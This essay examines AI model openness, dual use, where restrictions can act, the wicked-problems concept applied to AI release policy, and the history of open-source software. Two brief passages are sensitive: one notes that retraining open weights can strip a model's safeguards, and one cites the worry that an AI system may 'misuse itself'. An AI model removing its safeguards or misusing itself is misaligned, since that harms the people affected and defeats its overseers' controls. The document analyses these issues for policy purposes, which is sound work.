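# Wicked problems in technology policy and the conflict over dual-use open science

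## Open research, dual use and what it means to restrict AI

Open science is the practice of publishing methods, data and results so that anyone can check and build on them. Much of modern computing, including the research behind today's artificial intelligence (AI), developed through open science or its counterpart in programming, open-source software. Some published work also helps people who want to do harm. In 2019 the American developer OpenAI held back a language model for fear of misuse, and companies, governments and researchers have argued ever since over whether to withhold some AI abilities from the public. Policy scholars often call such disputes wicked problems, meaning that the parties cannot agree on how to state the problem neutrally, let alone on a final answer.

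### What "open" covers

The UN Digital Library's thesaurus entry *Open Science* describes the term as an umbrella for several movements that aim to make scientific knowledge available, accessible and reusable for everyone. UNESCO (2021) adopted a formal recommendation in favour of open science, partly to promote fairness between rich and poor countries. It also argues that open science improves the quality of research, because scrutiny and criticism from outsiders expose errors and give governments firmer evidence to act on.

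Open-source software applies a similar idea to programs. Source code is the text that programmers write, as distinct from the instructions a computer runs. The usual test is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), a list of ten criteria for distributing software. Anyone must be free to obtain the code, change it and pass it on, and the licence may not exclude any person, group or field of work. The definition gives business and genetic research as examples of such fields.

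AI models fit that definition badly, because a model has no single source text. A developer collects training data, writes code that feeds the data through a network, and runs that code on many specialised chips. The run adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network predicts its data well. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yet anyone with the weights, a modest amount of code and enough computing power can run the model without seeing the data. So a developer can publish or withhold five things more or less independently: a paper about the work, the code, the data, the weights, and a service that lets other people use the model.

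A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service its developer controls. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes it from the user's side as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text. The procedure may involve several models, with extra processing before and after, and the user cannot tell whether it does.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Open-source AI, as defined in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, must also include the training software and all the training data that the developer may legally share. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions an open letter on open-weight models that a coalition of US technology firms signed in July 2026.

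Three models show the difference: Claude 4 from the American company Anthropic, Llama 3.1 from Meta, and Apertus 1.5 from a group of Swiss public institutions. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents the Swiss model down to the individual dataset.

| | Claude 4 (closed) | Llama 3.1 (open-weight) | Apertus 1.5 (fully open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Report on tests, without the training recipe | Technical report | Technical report with the recipe |
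| Code | Not public | Code to run the model, not to train it | Code for data preparation, training and evaluation |
| Data | Not public | Shares by broad category | Every dataset listed and open to download |
| Weights | Not public | Download under Meta's own licence | Download after assent to a use policy |
| Service | Only on Anthropic's terms | Many companies host it | Outside companies can host it |

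Most models that people call "open source" belong in the middle column. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosing how a developer trained a model. All 14 open-source releases supplied training code and data that outsiders could replicate, while none of the 27 open-weight releases supplied either. This is partly because the availability of code and data helped determine which group a model went into. The grouping explains the trend over time less easily. Across 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, disclosure fell in eleven and rose in six.

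The open-source label matters commercially because the European Union's AI Act may exempt models with an open-source licence from some reporting and oversight rules, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The meaning of "open source" is still in dispute, mainly over data. The Open Source Initiative's definition lets a developer describe data that it cannot share, while stricter proposals for a European definition, cited in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), would allow only data that anyone may redistribute.

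Openness is also a choice a developer makes about a model at a particular time, and it can change. The Chinese company Moonshot kept Kimi K3 closed for eleven days, opening its service on 16 July 2026 and publishing the weights on 27 July, according to the release dates in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes how OpenAI released its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights, withheld the weights of GPT-3 and its successors, and later released an open-weight family called gpt-oss.

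### Two meanings of dual use

*Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) traces the term "dual use" to export control, where it described goods made for civilian purposes that an army could also use. A 2021 EU regulation still defines it that way. The regulation covers software and technology as well as physical goods, including items that could help someone develop or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Research ethics commonly uses a wider definition, under which a finding or tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, military or not.

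Harmful use and military use do not always coincide. A gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom does harm without any military purpose, while an army that repairs its own payroll software is using a tool militarily but hurting nobody. Disputes over releasing AI models are mostly about harmful use, the wider sense of "dual use", though export licensing still depends on the narrower, military sense.

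Hähnel gives the example of an algorithm that recognises patterns. In a weapon it could pick out targets, and with adaptation it could pick out cancer cells in a clinic. Somebody has to fit the algorithm to each job with different data and equipment, so an observer could at least tell at that stage which job is under way.

The search for software flaws has no separate harmful stage. A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended, such as hand over a file of passwords. Defenders and attackers both need to know where the flaw is and what input triggers it, so their work differs only afterwards, when they write a patch or a break-in. A developer therefore cannot remove a model's ability to find flaws for attackers and keep its ability to find them for defenders. Questioning the user helps only a little, because a request to check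 a program for weaknesses reads the same whether it comes from the program's maintainers or a thief. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep agent, which reportedly foiled attempts to exploit a flaw in 2025, and warn that such tools may also help attackers.

Hähnel asks whether dual use resides in the thing itself, the intention of whoever holds it, or the social setting. Intention alone is a poor criterion, because a determined person can turn almost any object into a weapon, and a term that broad is no use to a regulator. Hähnel favours the social setting, with elements of the other two views. Flaw-finding is a good reason to give the thing itself some weight, because it helps with both repair and attack, whoever the user is.

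In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones argues that both pairs of opposites are too simple, because knowledge moves between settings, other people recombine it, and no single person or institution oversees the whole process. Williams-Jones also objects to people using the term to accuse researchers of recklessness, or as a shortcut to broad restrictions that nobody has analysed.

### Where a restriction can act

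A restriction here means any rule or practice that limits who may build, publish, download or use an AI capability. It can apply to research topics, publication, model weights, access to a service, computing hardware, or use. Governments impose some restrictions, and developers impose others on themselves. What the law permits is a separate question. A restriction at any of these points burdens someone, often someone other than the person it is meant to stop.

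The earliest point at which AI can be restricted is the choice of what to work on. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the company also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to gain time for safety measures. The burden of such a restriction falls first on the company that adopts it, whose product comes out later, and on its customers, who have to wait, while a rival that carries on at full speed faces no delay.

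In February 2019 OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 in a paper but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the largest version. OpenAI released those weights 264 days after the announcement. Until then, other researchers could not test claims about the full model.

A developer can also publish a paper about a model and offer the model as a service without releasing its weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight releases, issued rules on 3 December 2026 for deciding when to release weights. Liu reports that the company sorts each new model into one of three tiers for each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model weaker than the best open-weight model in that area can be released after ordinary safety tests. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model, but is weaker than the frontier models that companies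 offer through controlled services, needs further analysis and the approval of an internal committee. If a model is at or beyond that frontier, DeepSeek will publish its weights only if tests show that it falls well below the company's limits for unacceptable risk. DeepSeek runs these tests without the filters that protect its own service, because the filters are not released with the weights.

When a developer withholds a model's weights, people who need to run or alter the model themselves lose out. Bengio and colleagues single out communities in poorer regions, which cannot afford to train their own model and may want one in a language that large companies neglect. Withholding weights can also benefit the developer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicting that everyone would come to see open-sourcing AI as unwise, then gives a commercial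 explanation, that the industry became secretive at about the time its models began to be worth money. Both explanations can be true of the same decision, so it is hard for outsiders to judge a company's stated reasons.

When a developer offers an AI model as a service, it decides who may have an account. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China, wherever those companies operate, citing security as a reason. The rule also blocks routine uses, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore getting help with invoices.

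Hardware controls are the least selective of the six kinds of restriction. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. The same chips can train models for weapons research or for translation, so the requirement also harms Chinese universities and ordinary businesses, as well as the American chipmakers that lose sales.

Finally, developers can restrict use by letting anyone have the model on condition that they do not do certain things with it. The download page for Apertus, for example, records each person's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. Such conditions fit poorly with the open-source tradition, whose definition forbids licences from ruling out any field of activity. Developers also have limited means of enforcing licence terms against misuse of open-weight models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). As a result, the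 burden falls on users who follow the terms and on people harmed by users who don't.

Choosing between earlier and later points among the six involves a tradeoff. A limit on research or chips stops good and bad uses alike, because the two are not yet separate at that stage. A limit on use stops only misuse, but someone has to detect it, and nobody is watching when a person runs downloaded weights on a private machine. This makes an ability like flaw-finding difficult to restrict, because repair and attack differ only in use, the stage a developer controls least when the weights are open.

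Open AI is contested because the features that let strangers check, repair and extend a result also let them misuse it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, starts from this problem, which applies to each feature of open models. Inspecting the weights may reveal a bias that the developer missed or a weakness to attack. Retraining can teach the model a neglected language or strip out its safeguards. Running the model on local computers lets a clinic keep patients' records from third parties, but it also lets a swindler hide fraud from the developer.

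## What a wicked problem is, and whether the concept holds up

The term "wicked problem" comes from Berkeley in the 1960s. It first appeared in print in *Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967), a guest editorial in *Management Science* that credited a recent seminar by Horst Rittel of the University of California's architecture department. The paper most people now cite is *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), which Rittel later wrote with Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning on the same campus. They argued that policy problems have no neutral formulation, no stopping rule and no true-or-false solution, so science cannot solve them the way it solves scientific problems.

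### The failure of expert planning

Rittel and Webber wrote when many Americans were protesting against the experts who served them. People objected to redevelopment projects, school programmes, styles of policing and the routes of new highways. The timing seemed odd to Rittel and Webber, because the professions under attack were just becoming good at their jobs.

In their account, engineers and officials had already paved the streets, piped clean water into nearly every building and laid sewers. People mostly agreed that mud and disease were bad, so a government could hand the work to technicians and judge it by efficiency, meaning how few resources a given task used. By the 1960s those relatively easy problems had been solved. The harder ones that remained raised questions about who gained and who lost among groups with different values, and fixing a problem in one part of a city could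 cause a worse one elsewhere in it.

When Rittel and Webber wrote their 1973 paper, the US government was trying to make planning more systematic. Presidents set up bodies to define national goals, and a new budgeting method required agencies to state the outcomes they wanted. Many planners envisioned an ideal system that would continuously search for goals, forecast changes, simulate possible actions, monitor the results and correct its own errors. Rittel and Webber thought such a system unattainable and perhaps undesirable, because social theory was too weak to support the forecasts and the public had too many conflicting aims for a planner to pursue just one. Vermaas and Pesch (2020), in *Revisiting Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, stress that the paper was written amid distrust of professionals, and count wickedness as only the second of its three dilemmas.

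Rittel and Webber thought planners were wrong to treat social problems like those of scientists and engineers, which are mostly tame. Their examples of tame problems are solving an equation, working out the structure of a chemical compound and forcing checkmate in five moves. Any of these may be very hard, but the goal is clear, and so is whether someone has reached it. Wicked problems lack both features. Rittel and Webber counted nearly all public policy problems as wicked, from choosing the route of a freeway to setting the rate of a tax. They used "wicked" as a doctor uses "malignant", without suggesting that anybody meant harm.

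### Ten properties

Rittel and Webber gave wicked problems ten properties. The examples here are theirs, apart from the housing estate and the dam.

1. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Which facts a planner needs in order to understand poverty depends on which remedies the planner has in mind. A complete description would therefore require a list of every conceivable remedy in advance.
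2. It has no stopping rule. A chess player recognises checkmate, but a planner stops when time, money or patience runs out, and more work might always have led to a better plan.
3. Its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false. Chemists can check one another's formulas against shared criteria. With a public plan, many people have an equal right to judge, they judge by their own interests and values, and none of them can set the rule for everyone else.
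4. No test of a solution is immediate or final. Consequences spread for an almost unlimited time, and later harm may outweigh earlier gains. A housing estate can look like a success when the first families move in and a failure thirty years on.
5. Every attempt counts, because planners cannot learn by trial and error. Nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it, and the effects of an experimental curriculum follow the pupils into adult life.
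6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions or all the permissible moves. Chess has a finite set of rules. Against street crime, a city might disarm the police, repeal the laws that make certain acts criminal, or even hand out free loot to would-be thieves.
7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique. A city building a subway may look like San Francisco on a map, yet its commuters may behave so differently that San Francisco's solutions would fail there.
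8. Every wicked problem can be a symptom of another one. Street crime may be a symptom of poverty, of wealth or of moral decay. The broader the diagnosis, the harder it is to act on, but a narrow repair can make the broader problem worse. An office that computerises its paperwork saves money and then finds it harder to reorganise.
9. People can explain the problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. Suppose a city hires more police because it blames crime on a shortage of them, and offences still rise. Supporters can reply that crime would otherwise have risen even faster, or that it is too early to tell, and no decisive test can refute them.
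10. The planner has no right to be wrong. Scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis turns out false. A planner whose dam floods a village is answerable to the villagers.

### Why describing the problem already favours a solution

The first property matters most for policy, because Rittel and Webber concluded from it that formulating a wicked problem and solving it are the same process, with each step in the diagnosis also a step towards a remedy. They illustrate this with a planner who asks what poverty is. If it is low income, the planner must ask what causes low income, and the answer might be a weak economy or a lack of skills among workers. A planner who settles on skills has turned poverty into a problem of education and must then find the fault in the schools. One who starts from poor mental health will instead blame inadequate services, then perhaps a shortage of community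 centres, and will recommend building some.

If Rittel and Webber are right, planners cannot follow the usual order of work. Systems engineering textbooks told them to understand the problem, gather information, analyse it and then work out a solution, but nobody can tell which information to gather without some idea of the solution. Mathematical optimisation has the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which plans are allowed, what limits apply and how to measure success before a computer can find the best plan. Rittel and Webber regarded those choices as the wicked part and the calculation as less important. They recommended replacing the fixed stages with a process of argument, in which the participants gradually form a picture of the problem and the solution at the same time.

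Disputes over AI models that find security flaws follow the same pattern. Someone who describes the problem as criminals obtaining such a model already leans towards withholding it, and will want figures on attacks. Someone who thinks the problem is that too much software goes unrepaired will want to know how quickly maintainers fix flaws, and to them the model seems like part of the solution. A third person may worry that a few companies control a tool everyone needs, and will look at prices and market shares. Each could collect accurate data for years without addressing the others' concerns.

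Still, the claim that formulation and solution are identical goes too far. A diagnosis rules out some remedies and draws attention to others, but it seldom leaves only one. People who blame poverty on a lack of skills can still disagree about schools and apprenticeships. A diagnosis can also be wrong. Someone who blamed break-ins on models that find software flaws would have reason to reconsider if most break-ins used stolen passwords. Rittel and Webber's weaker claim that no description of a policy problem is neutral between the remedies still holds.

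### Critics of the contrast with science

The idea of a wicked problem has become very popular. Arrhenius and Roussos (2025) report in *De lömska lömska problemen* ("The wicked, wicked problems") that a Google Scholar search found about 2,000 articles with the term in the title and more than 90,000 that used it in the text. The two philosophers think this popularity is undeserved.

They argue, as the policy scholars Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe had before them, that the contrast between wicked and tame problems depends on a false picture of science. Natural scientists also face problems that are hard to define and solutions that are hard to test. Climate researchers, for example, have to model how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Their disagreements look technical, but the modelling choices affect later results of great moral and political importance.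 The lack of a stopping rule isn't special to social policy either, because people often abandon even trivial problems when they run out of time or money.

Arrhenius and Roussos also accuse Rittel and Webber of ignoring what social scientists can do. The economists Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee received the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for field experiments on how to reduce poverty, Rittel and Webber's leading example of a wicked problem. In such an experiment, researchers typically offer a programme to some people and compare them with similar people who did not get it. This can show whether a particular programme helps, even though it cannot settle what poverty is.

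The critics find the claims about freeways and subways just as exaggerated. Engineers can correct a badly built road. Every road is unique in the way every patient is, and medicine is still useful because patients have enough in common. Planners can likewise learn from another city's subway without copying its blueprints. Criminologists need not choose one cause of street crime, because they can ask which combination of causes best fits the evidence. Natural scientists also sometimes rescue a failing hypothesis with extra assumptions, so the habit is not unique to policy.

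These objections refute the general claim that nobody can learn about policy by trial and error, but some policies cannot be tested first. An economist can offer cash to one village and compare it with another. A developer that publishes a powerful model's weights cannot take them back, and because they become available to everyone at once, there is no comparison group. Rittel and Webber's warning about one-shot decisions therefore applies better to an open-weight release than to the freeway they used as an example.

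Arrhenius and Roussos cite a suggestion by Catrien Termeer and colleagues that Rittel and Webber offered the ten points as arguments against a supposedly rational style of planning, and that later readers turned them into a definition. This would explain the exaggeration. It would also undermine the common practice of declaring a new problem wicked by checking it against each property on the list. Rittel and Webber never made clear whether a wicked problem needs all ten properties or only some.

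### Political distance between the parties

Arrhenius and Roussos find it strange that the ten properties leave out open political conflict. The 1973 paper does discuss it, but mostly in its closing pages, where Rittel and Webber observe that one group's solution is another group's problem. They add that handing the decision to experts does not help, because experts are also political players with their own ideas of what is good.

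Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the concept of a wicked problem altogether and say that policy scholars already had better concepts before 1973. Their alternative centres on conflict. In their account, how problematic an issue is depends on the distance between the people who inquire into it. This distance is mainly political and consists of differences in ideas, interests, institutions and practices. An issue becomes highly problematic only when the parties stay so far apart that they cannot reach even partial answers. Officials cope by breaking the issue into smaller questions, closing some and opening others, while negotiating to bring the parties closer together.

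Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, do not treat wickedness as a property of the problem itself, because they see a problem as a judgment that things are not as they ought to be. Such a judgment always combines a belief about the facts with a belief about what is desirable. They draw on the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who distinguished well-structured problems from ill-structured ones in 1973, the year of Rittel and Webber's paper. Simon thought that most problems start out ill-structured, and that some now look like textbook exercises only because professionals spent a long time dividing them into parts and adding constraints. The same issue can therefore be unstructured at one time and structured at another, and a shift in power or a surprising event can undo the structure.

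This account has the advantage of explaining why equally complicated issues provoke such different amounts of conflict. Arrhenius and Roussos compare climate change, which is bitterly political in some countries, with the over-fertilisation of lakes and seas, which is also complex but much less politicised. The account also gives us reason to be suspicious when a powerful group calls an issue purely technical. Hoppe and Turnbull warn that people in power can make a problem look structured by suppressing the questions that others would ask.

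But political distance cannot be the whole explanation. Even if every government and AI company agreed on how much risk of cyberattack was acceptable, they would still not know whether a particular release exceeded it. Hoppe and Turnbull allow for this elsewhere in their theory, which sorts problems by how certain people are of the facts as well as how far they agree on norms and interests.

### All social problems, or almost none

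It is also unclear which problems deserve the label. Arrhenius and Roussos count five of the ten properties that seem to occur in every social policy problem: it has no definitive formulation, no true-or-false answer, no final test and no complete list of solutions, and it is connected to other problems. If these five are enough to make a problem wicked, calling a social policy problem wicked adds no information. Churchman noticed this at the start, inferring from the discussion at Rittel's seminar that non-wicked problems occur only in places of play, such as the nursery school and the university.

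Read strictly, the definition has the opposite fault of fitting too few problems. Arrhenius and Roussos cite the political scientist B. Guy Peters, who requires all ten properties and two more of his own, and concluded in 2017 that governments face relatively few truly wicked problems. Peters and Tarpey then surveyed policy experts for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* (2019), and the experts saw few problems, if any, as having all the attributes of wickedness.

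A survey of this kind measures opinion, and the experts might overlook a property that a problem has or use the same words in different ways. Even so, a category is of little use for sorting problems if specialists can find almost nothing to put in it. Peters and Tarpey conclude that the concept does not work as a strict category, but that knowing which particular attributes a problem has or lacks can still help people understand it.

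*Wicked Problems*, a later paper with the same main title as Churchman's editorial, replaces the fixed list with a wider range of possible characteristics, some of which also apply to problems called messy, ill-defined or complex. It also rejects the idea that wickedness is simply an objective property of certain problems. This makes the word more flexible but harder to use consistently. Arrhenius and Roussos complain that several competing redefinitions each have hundreds of citations, so people who call a problem wicked may think they agree when they mean different things.

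The short definition of a wicked problem, as one with no neutral formulation, no stopping rule and no true-or-false solution, is also broad. It fits parking charges as well as restrictions on AI capabilities. Calling AI policy wicked in this sense is correct but does little to distinguish it from other policy. It is more useful to specify which properties of wicked problems AI policy has, and how strongly.

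### Degrees of wickedness

Many scholars have therefore replaced the sharp line between tame and wicked problems with a scale. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, object to writers who treat wicked problems as uniformly complex and impossible to define or solve. Their typology sorts problems along dimensions such as how hard the problem is to understand and how diverse and irreconcilable the people and institutions involved are. A problem may be high on one dimension and low on another.

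The distinction affects what governments should do. Alford and Head criticise the standard advice to bring all the stakeholders together whatever the problem, and instead match different forms of collaboration to different types of problem. They also propose a more modest standard of success. Governments rarely solve a very wicked problem, but they can improve the situation or manage it better, and Alford and Head think that may be enough.

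A similar, more recent typology by Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco has two dimensions. One is the complexity of the system, which rises with the number of interacting parts and feedback loops. The other is how much stakeholders differ in values, knowledge and power. *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), a summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), illustrates the typology with the COVID-19 pandemic.

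| | Stakeholders mostly agree | Stakeholders diverge sharply |
|---|---|---|
| **Manageable system** | Tame complexity: delivering food to vulnerable people during lockdown | Social dilemma: setting rules for remote work |
| **System hard to understand** | Complex analytical problem: allocating hospital resources to COVID-19 patients | Complex societal problem: limiting the pandemic's effect on mental health |

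Questions about restricting AI fall into all four cells. Counting how many known flaws a model can find in a fixed set of programs is fairly tame. Estimating how many extra attacks releasing the model would cause across the world's software is a hard analytical problem, even for people who all want fewer attacks. Whether an American company should serve the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm is closer to a social dilemma, because the likely uses may be easy to describe but the governments and companies involved want different things. Deciding whether to publish a powerful model's weights combines all these difficulties.

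The typology's main practical lesson is that the two kinds of difficulty call for different treatment. ANZSOG advises more analysis, coordination and adaptive learning where the system is complex, and more attention to legitimacy, trust and inclusion where stakeholders diverge. Washington and Beijing would still disagree after another year of tests on the model, and a well-run public consultation would not reveal how many hospitals criminals will attack.

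Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in the position paper *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, applies a similar scheme to AI system design. Where people contest the values, she recommends mapping the wider system and comparing options on several separate measures rather than a single combined score. Where knowledge is missing, she recommends foresight and plans that still work under deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the value of outcomes. Fully wicked problems need all of this, together with systems that people can monitor and revise.

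Ranking problems on a scale of wickedness is difficult because nobody has shown how to combine the dimensions. For example, it isn't obvious whether a dispute between hostile parties who have clear facts is more or less wicked than one between friendly parties who have none. A writer who calls a problem "very wicked" should therefore say on which dimension. This also makes the claim easier to check, since a shortage of evidence and conflicting interests have different signs.

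### Complex, super wicked or simply early

People often confuse wickedness with complexity. Pérez-Ortiz gives the example of a wind farm whose operator wants to turn each turbine to the angle that produces the most electricity overall. This problem is complex but tame, because the aim is clear, the system's boundaries are stable, and a meter shows whether the change worked. Using AI to monitor wildlife has features of a wicked problem. People disagree about the goals, and the monitoring can change how people use the land and how officials enforce the rules. It may also invade people's privacy.

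*Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012), a study of climate change, introduced four further features of "super wicked" problems. Time is running out, and the people who cause the problem are also trying to solve it. The central authority needed to address it is weak or does not exist. Partly for that reason, policies irrationally discount the future. Arrhenius and Roussos point out that these features seem to be independent of the original ten, so a super wicked problem is not simply an extremely wicked one. A problem could have a deadline and no competent authority even if everybody agreed on what to do.

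AI has some features of a super wicked problem. The companies that build the most capable models also decide many of the restrictions on them, and no world body can bind every developer. Whether time is running out is more contentious. People who expect AI systems to build much better successors soon believe that it is, while people who doubt this forecast see no reason to hurry. Calling AI super wicked can therefore assume that the forecast is right.

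The Collingridge dilemma, which the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, is mainly about timing. While a technology is new, people can change its course fairly easily, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) apply the first half to law, where regulators have to write rules before anyone can fully understand the impact of the technology or the rules.

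The dilemma would remain even if everyone held the same values, because people don't know a technology's effects early on and depend on it by the time they do. OpenAI faced the early problem in 2019, when it withheld the largest GPT-2 model without knowing whether anyone would misuse it. A government that wanted to restrict open-weight models now would face the later one, since companies, laboratories and public bodies have already built on them. Leech and colleagues give another reason to consider AI an extreme case. Most new technologies do harm through accidents or human misuse, but an AI system may also "misuse itself".

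A problem can be complex, wicked and subject to the Collingridge dilemma at once, but the remedies differ. Better computation helps with complexity, and a rule that officials can easily revise helps with the Collingridge dilemma. A wicked problem also involves a conflict over what the rule is for, which neither remedy will settle.

### Sharpening a problem until part of it has an answer

Leech and colleagues review ten "hard problems" from AI2050, a research programme that Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund. They range from overcoming AI's technical limits to governing it well. Simson Garfinkel, who wrote the paper's discussion of wicked problems, argues that sufficiently realistic and precise versions of the ten are not wicked, and that some may have solutions, though he accepts that it is tempting to call them all wicked and move on.

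Garfinkel separates the parts of a problem that depend on facts from those that depend on values. He says the factual parts should have near-optimal solutions once people agree on a loss function, a formula that turns several measurements into one score for how bad an outcome is. City plumbing, for example, is not wicked, because engineers understand water and sewage well enough to design a nearly ideal network. A mass-transit system is closer to the wicked end because it involves many more choices, each with good and bad consequences for somebody.

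Under this method, some of the ten AI problems fit the definition of a wicked problem better than others. Researchers trying to overcome a technical limit can test a proposed solution and have accepted criteria for judging whether it works, so their problem fails at least two of Rittel and Webber's conditions. Garfinkel grants that problems directly involving human values, including responsible deployment, geopolitical disruption and governance, are better candidates for wickedness. People who prefer democracy would see progress in a technology that helps informed voters control their government, while people who want to protect a ruling elite would welcome very different breakthroughs.

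Whether to restrict an AI capability is mostly a question of deployment, geopolitics and governance, so it is one of the harder cases under Garfinkel's own classification. Rittel and Webber would also object to the step where people agree on a loss function, because they thought choosing how to measure success was the wicked part of the problem and what remained afterward was tame. They considered it morally objectionable for a planner to tame a wicked problem prematurely. A company might do this by replacing the question of whether its model is safe to release with a score on a test of hacking skill, publishing the score, and treating the matter as closed.

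Garfinkel's argument is still useful if readers don't expect it to produce a solution. Whether developers should publish models that find software flaws has no true-or-false answer, but researchers could test whether novices with such a model break into more test systems than novices with the tools already available. A negative result would weaken one argument for restriction, whatever anyone thinks about freedom or security. A government would still have to decide how much risk to accept and whose risk matters most. Simon's account of how problems acquire structure gives some reason to expect that patient work can answer more testable questions like this one.

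It matters who makes the problem more precise, and when. If a developer picks the test after seeing the results, opponents have good reason to think that the developer defined the problem to suit its preferred answer. Supporters and opponents of a release can make part of the problem tame by agreeing beforehand on which result would change their minds, even if they still disagree about the rest.

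## What open source gave computing, and whether the lesson carries over to AI

The usual argument for publishing model weights is that programmers and researchers shared their work for decades, computing became cheaper and better as a result, and so AI should develop the same way. In July 2026 a group of technology companies made this argument to the US government, which was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Their history was mostly right, but what people shared was largely standards, code and papers, and model weights differ from all of these.

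### How sharing built modern computing

The internet grew out of public standards. In 1969 the engineers building the Arpanet, a research network funded by the US military, began circulating technical proposals in memos called Requests for Comments. Eventually anyone could read them for free. A manufacturer could look up how a computer should divide a message into packets and address them, write software that did so, and connect its machines to a competitor's without asking permission. Each new machine made the network more useful to everyone already on it.

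The Unix operating system spread because universities could get its source code. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, began writing Unix in 1969. An antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of the software business, so it licensed the code to universities cheaply. Programmers at Berkeley fixed and extended it, and released their work as the Berkeley Software Distribution, or BSD. Their 1983 version included the internet's protocols, which gave other programmers a working example to copy. But AT&T still owned the original code, and it charged much more once a later settlement let it sell software.

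Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted software that no owner could make proprietary. He started the GNU project in 1983 to write a free operating system, according to the think tank R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, and published the GNU General Public License in 1989. The licence lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute a program, but people who distribute a changed version must publish its source code on the same terms. The main part GNU lacked was a kernel, the core program that shares out a computer's processor and memory. Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, wrote the Linux kernel in 1991 and soon adopted Stallman's licence. Rival companies could work on the same code because the licence stopped any of them from taking the joint work private. Linux now runs cloud services and supercomputers.

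AI researchers inherited these habits. Since 1991 scientists have posted papers on the preprint server arXiv, often months before a journal publishes them. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, two free programming libraries, automated the most tedious part of building a neural network, which is working out how to adjust each weight during training. A researcher describes the network, and others can rerun the experiment with the same few files. The R Street Institute includes shared data among these habits, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

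The most important AI design of the period, the Transformer, was also public. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, posted a paper describing it in June 2017. A Transformer relates every word in a passage to every other word at once, while earlier designs for language mostly read the words in order. This let chips process long texts in parallel, which made much larger training runs practical. OpenAI, a competitor, built its first GPT model on the design within a year.

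Closed models therefore build heavily on open research. The history also strongly supports publishing papers, standards and programming tools. It provides less evidence about publishing trained weights, because until recently few people outside research had any use for them.

### What open-source software is worth

The best-known estimate of the value of open-source software comes from a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. Economists normally value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. Hoffmann (2025) explains in *Public property as an economic factor* that this method fails for open-source software because the price is usually zero and nobody has to report using it.

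The three economists substituted the wages a company would have to pay programmers to rewrite the code for its price. They took the quantity from two datasets, one covering open-source code in the products companies sell and the other covering code on their websites. Rewriting all the code once would cost $4.15 billion, while the total would be $8.8 trillion if every company had to rewrite the code it uses. A package that would cost $100,000 to rewrite and is used by 1,000 companies would add $100,000 to the first total and $100 million to the second.

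The headline claim that companies would spend about three and a half times as much on software without open source is based on the larger figure, $8.8 trillion. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, and adding the $8.8 trillion brings the total to $12.2 trillion.

Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that if free software vanished, somebody would rebuild each package and sell it, and most companies would buy it rather than write their own. The working paper examines that case in an appendix, assuming a single firm rebuilds and sells the code, and arrives at just $177 million. That number is hard to take literally too, since it is far below the $4.15 billion needed to write the code. A world without open source would probably have some sellers, some duplicated work and prices well above zero, and neither method describes it.

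The result is uncertain even by the study's own method. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives the range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The foundation also sponsored the research, as Whitacre points out, and it exists to promote open-source projects.

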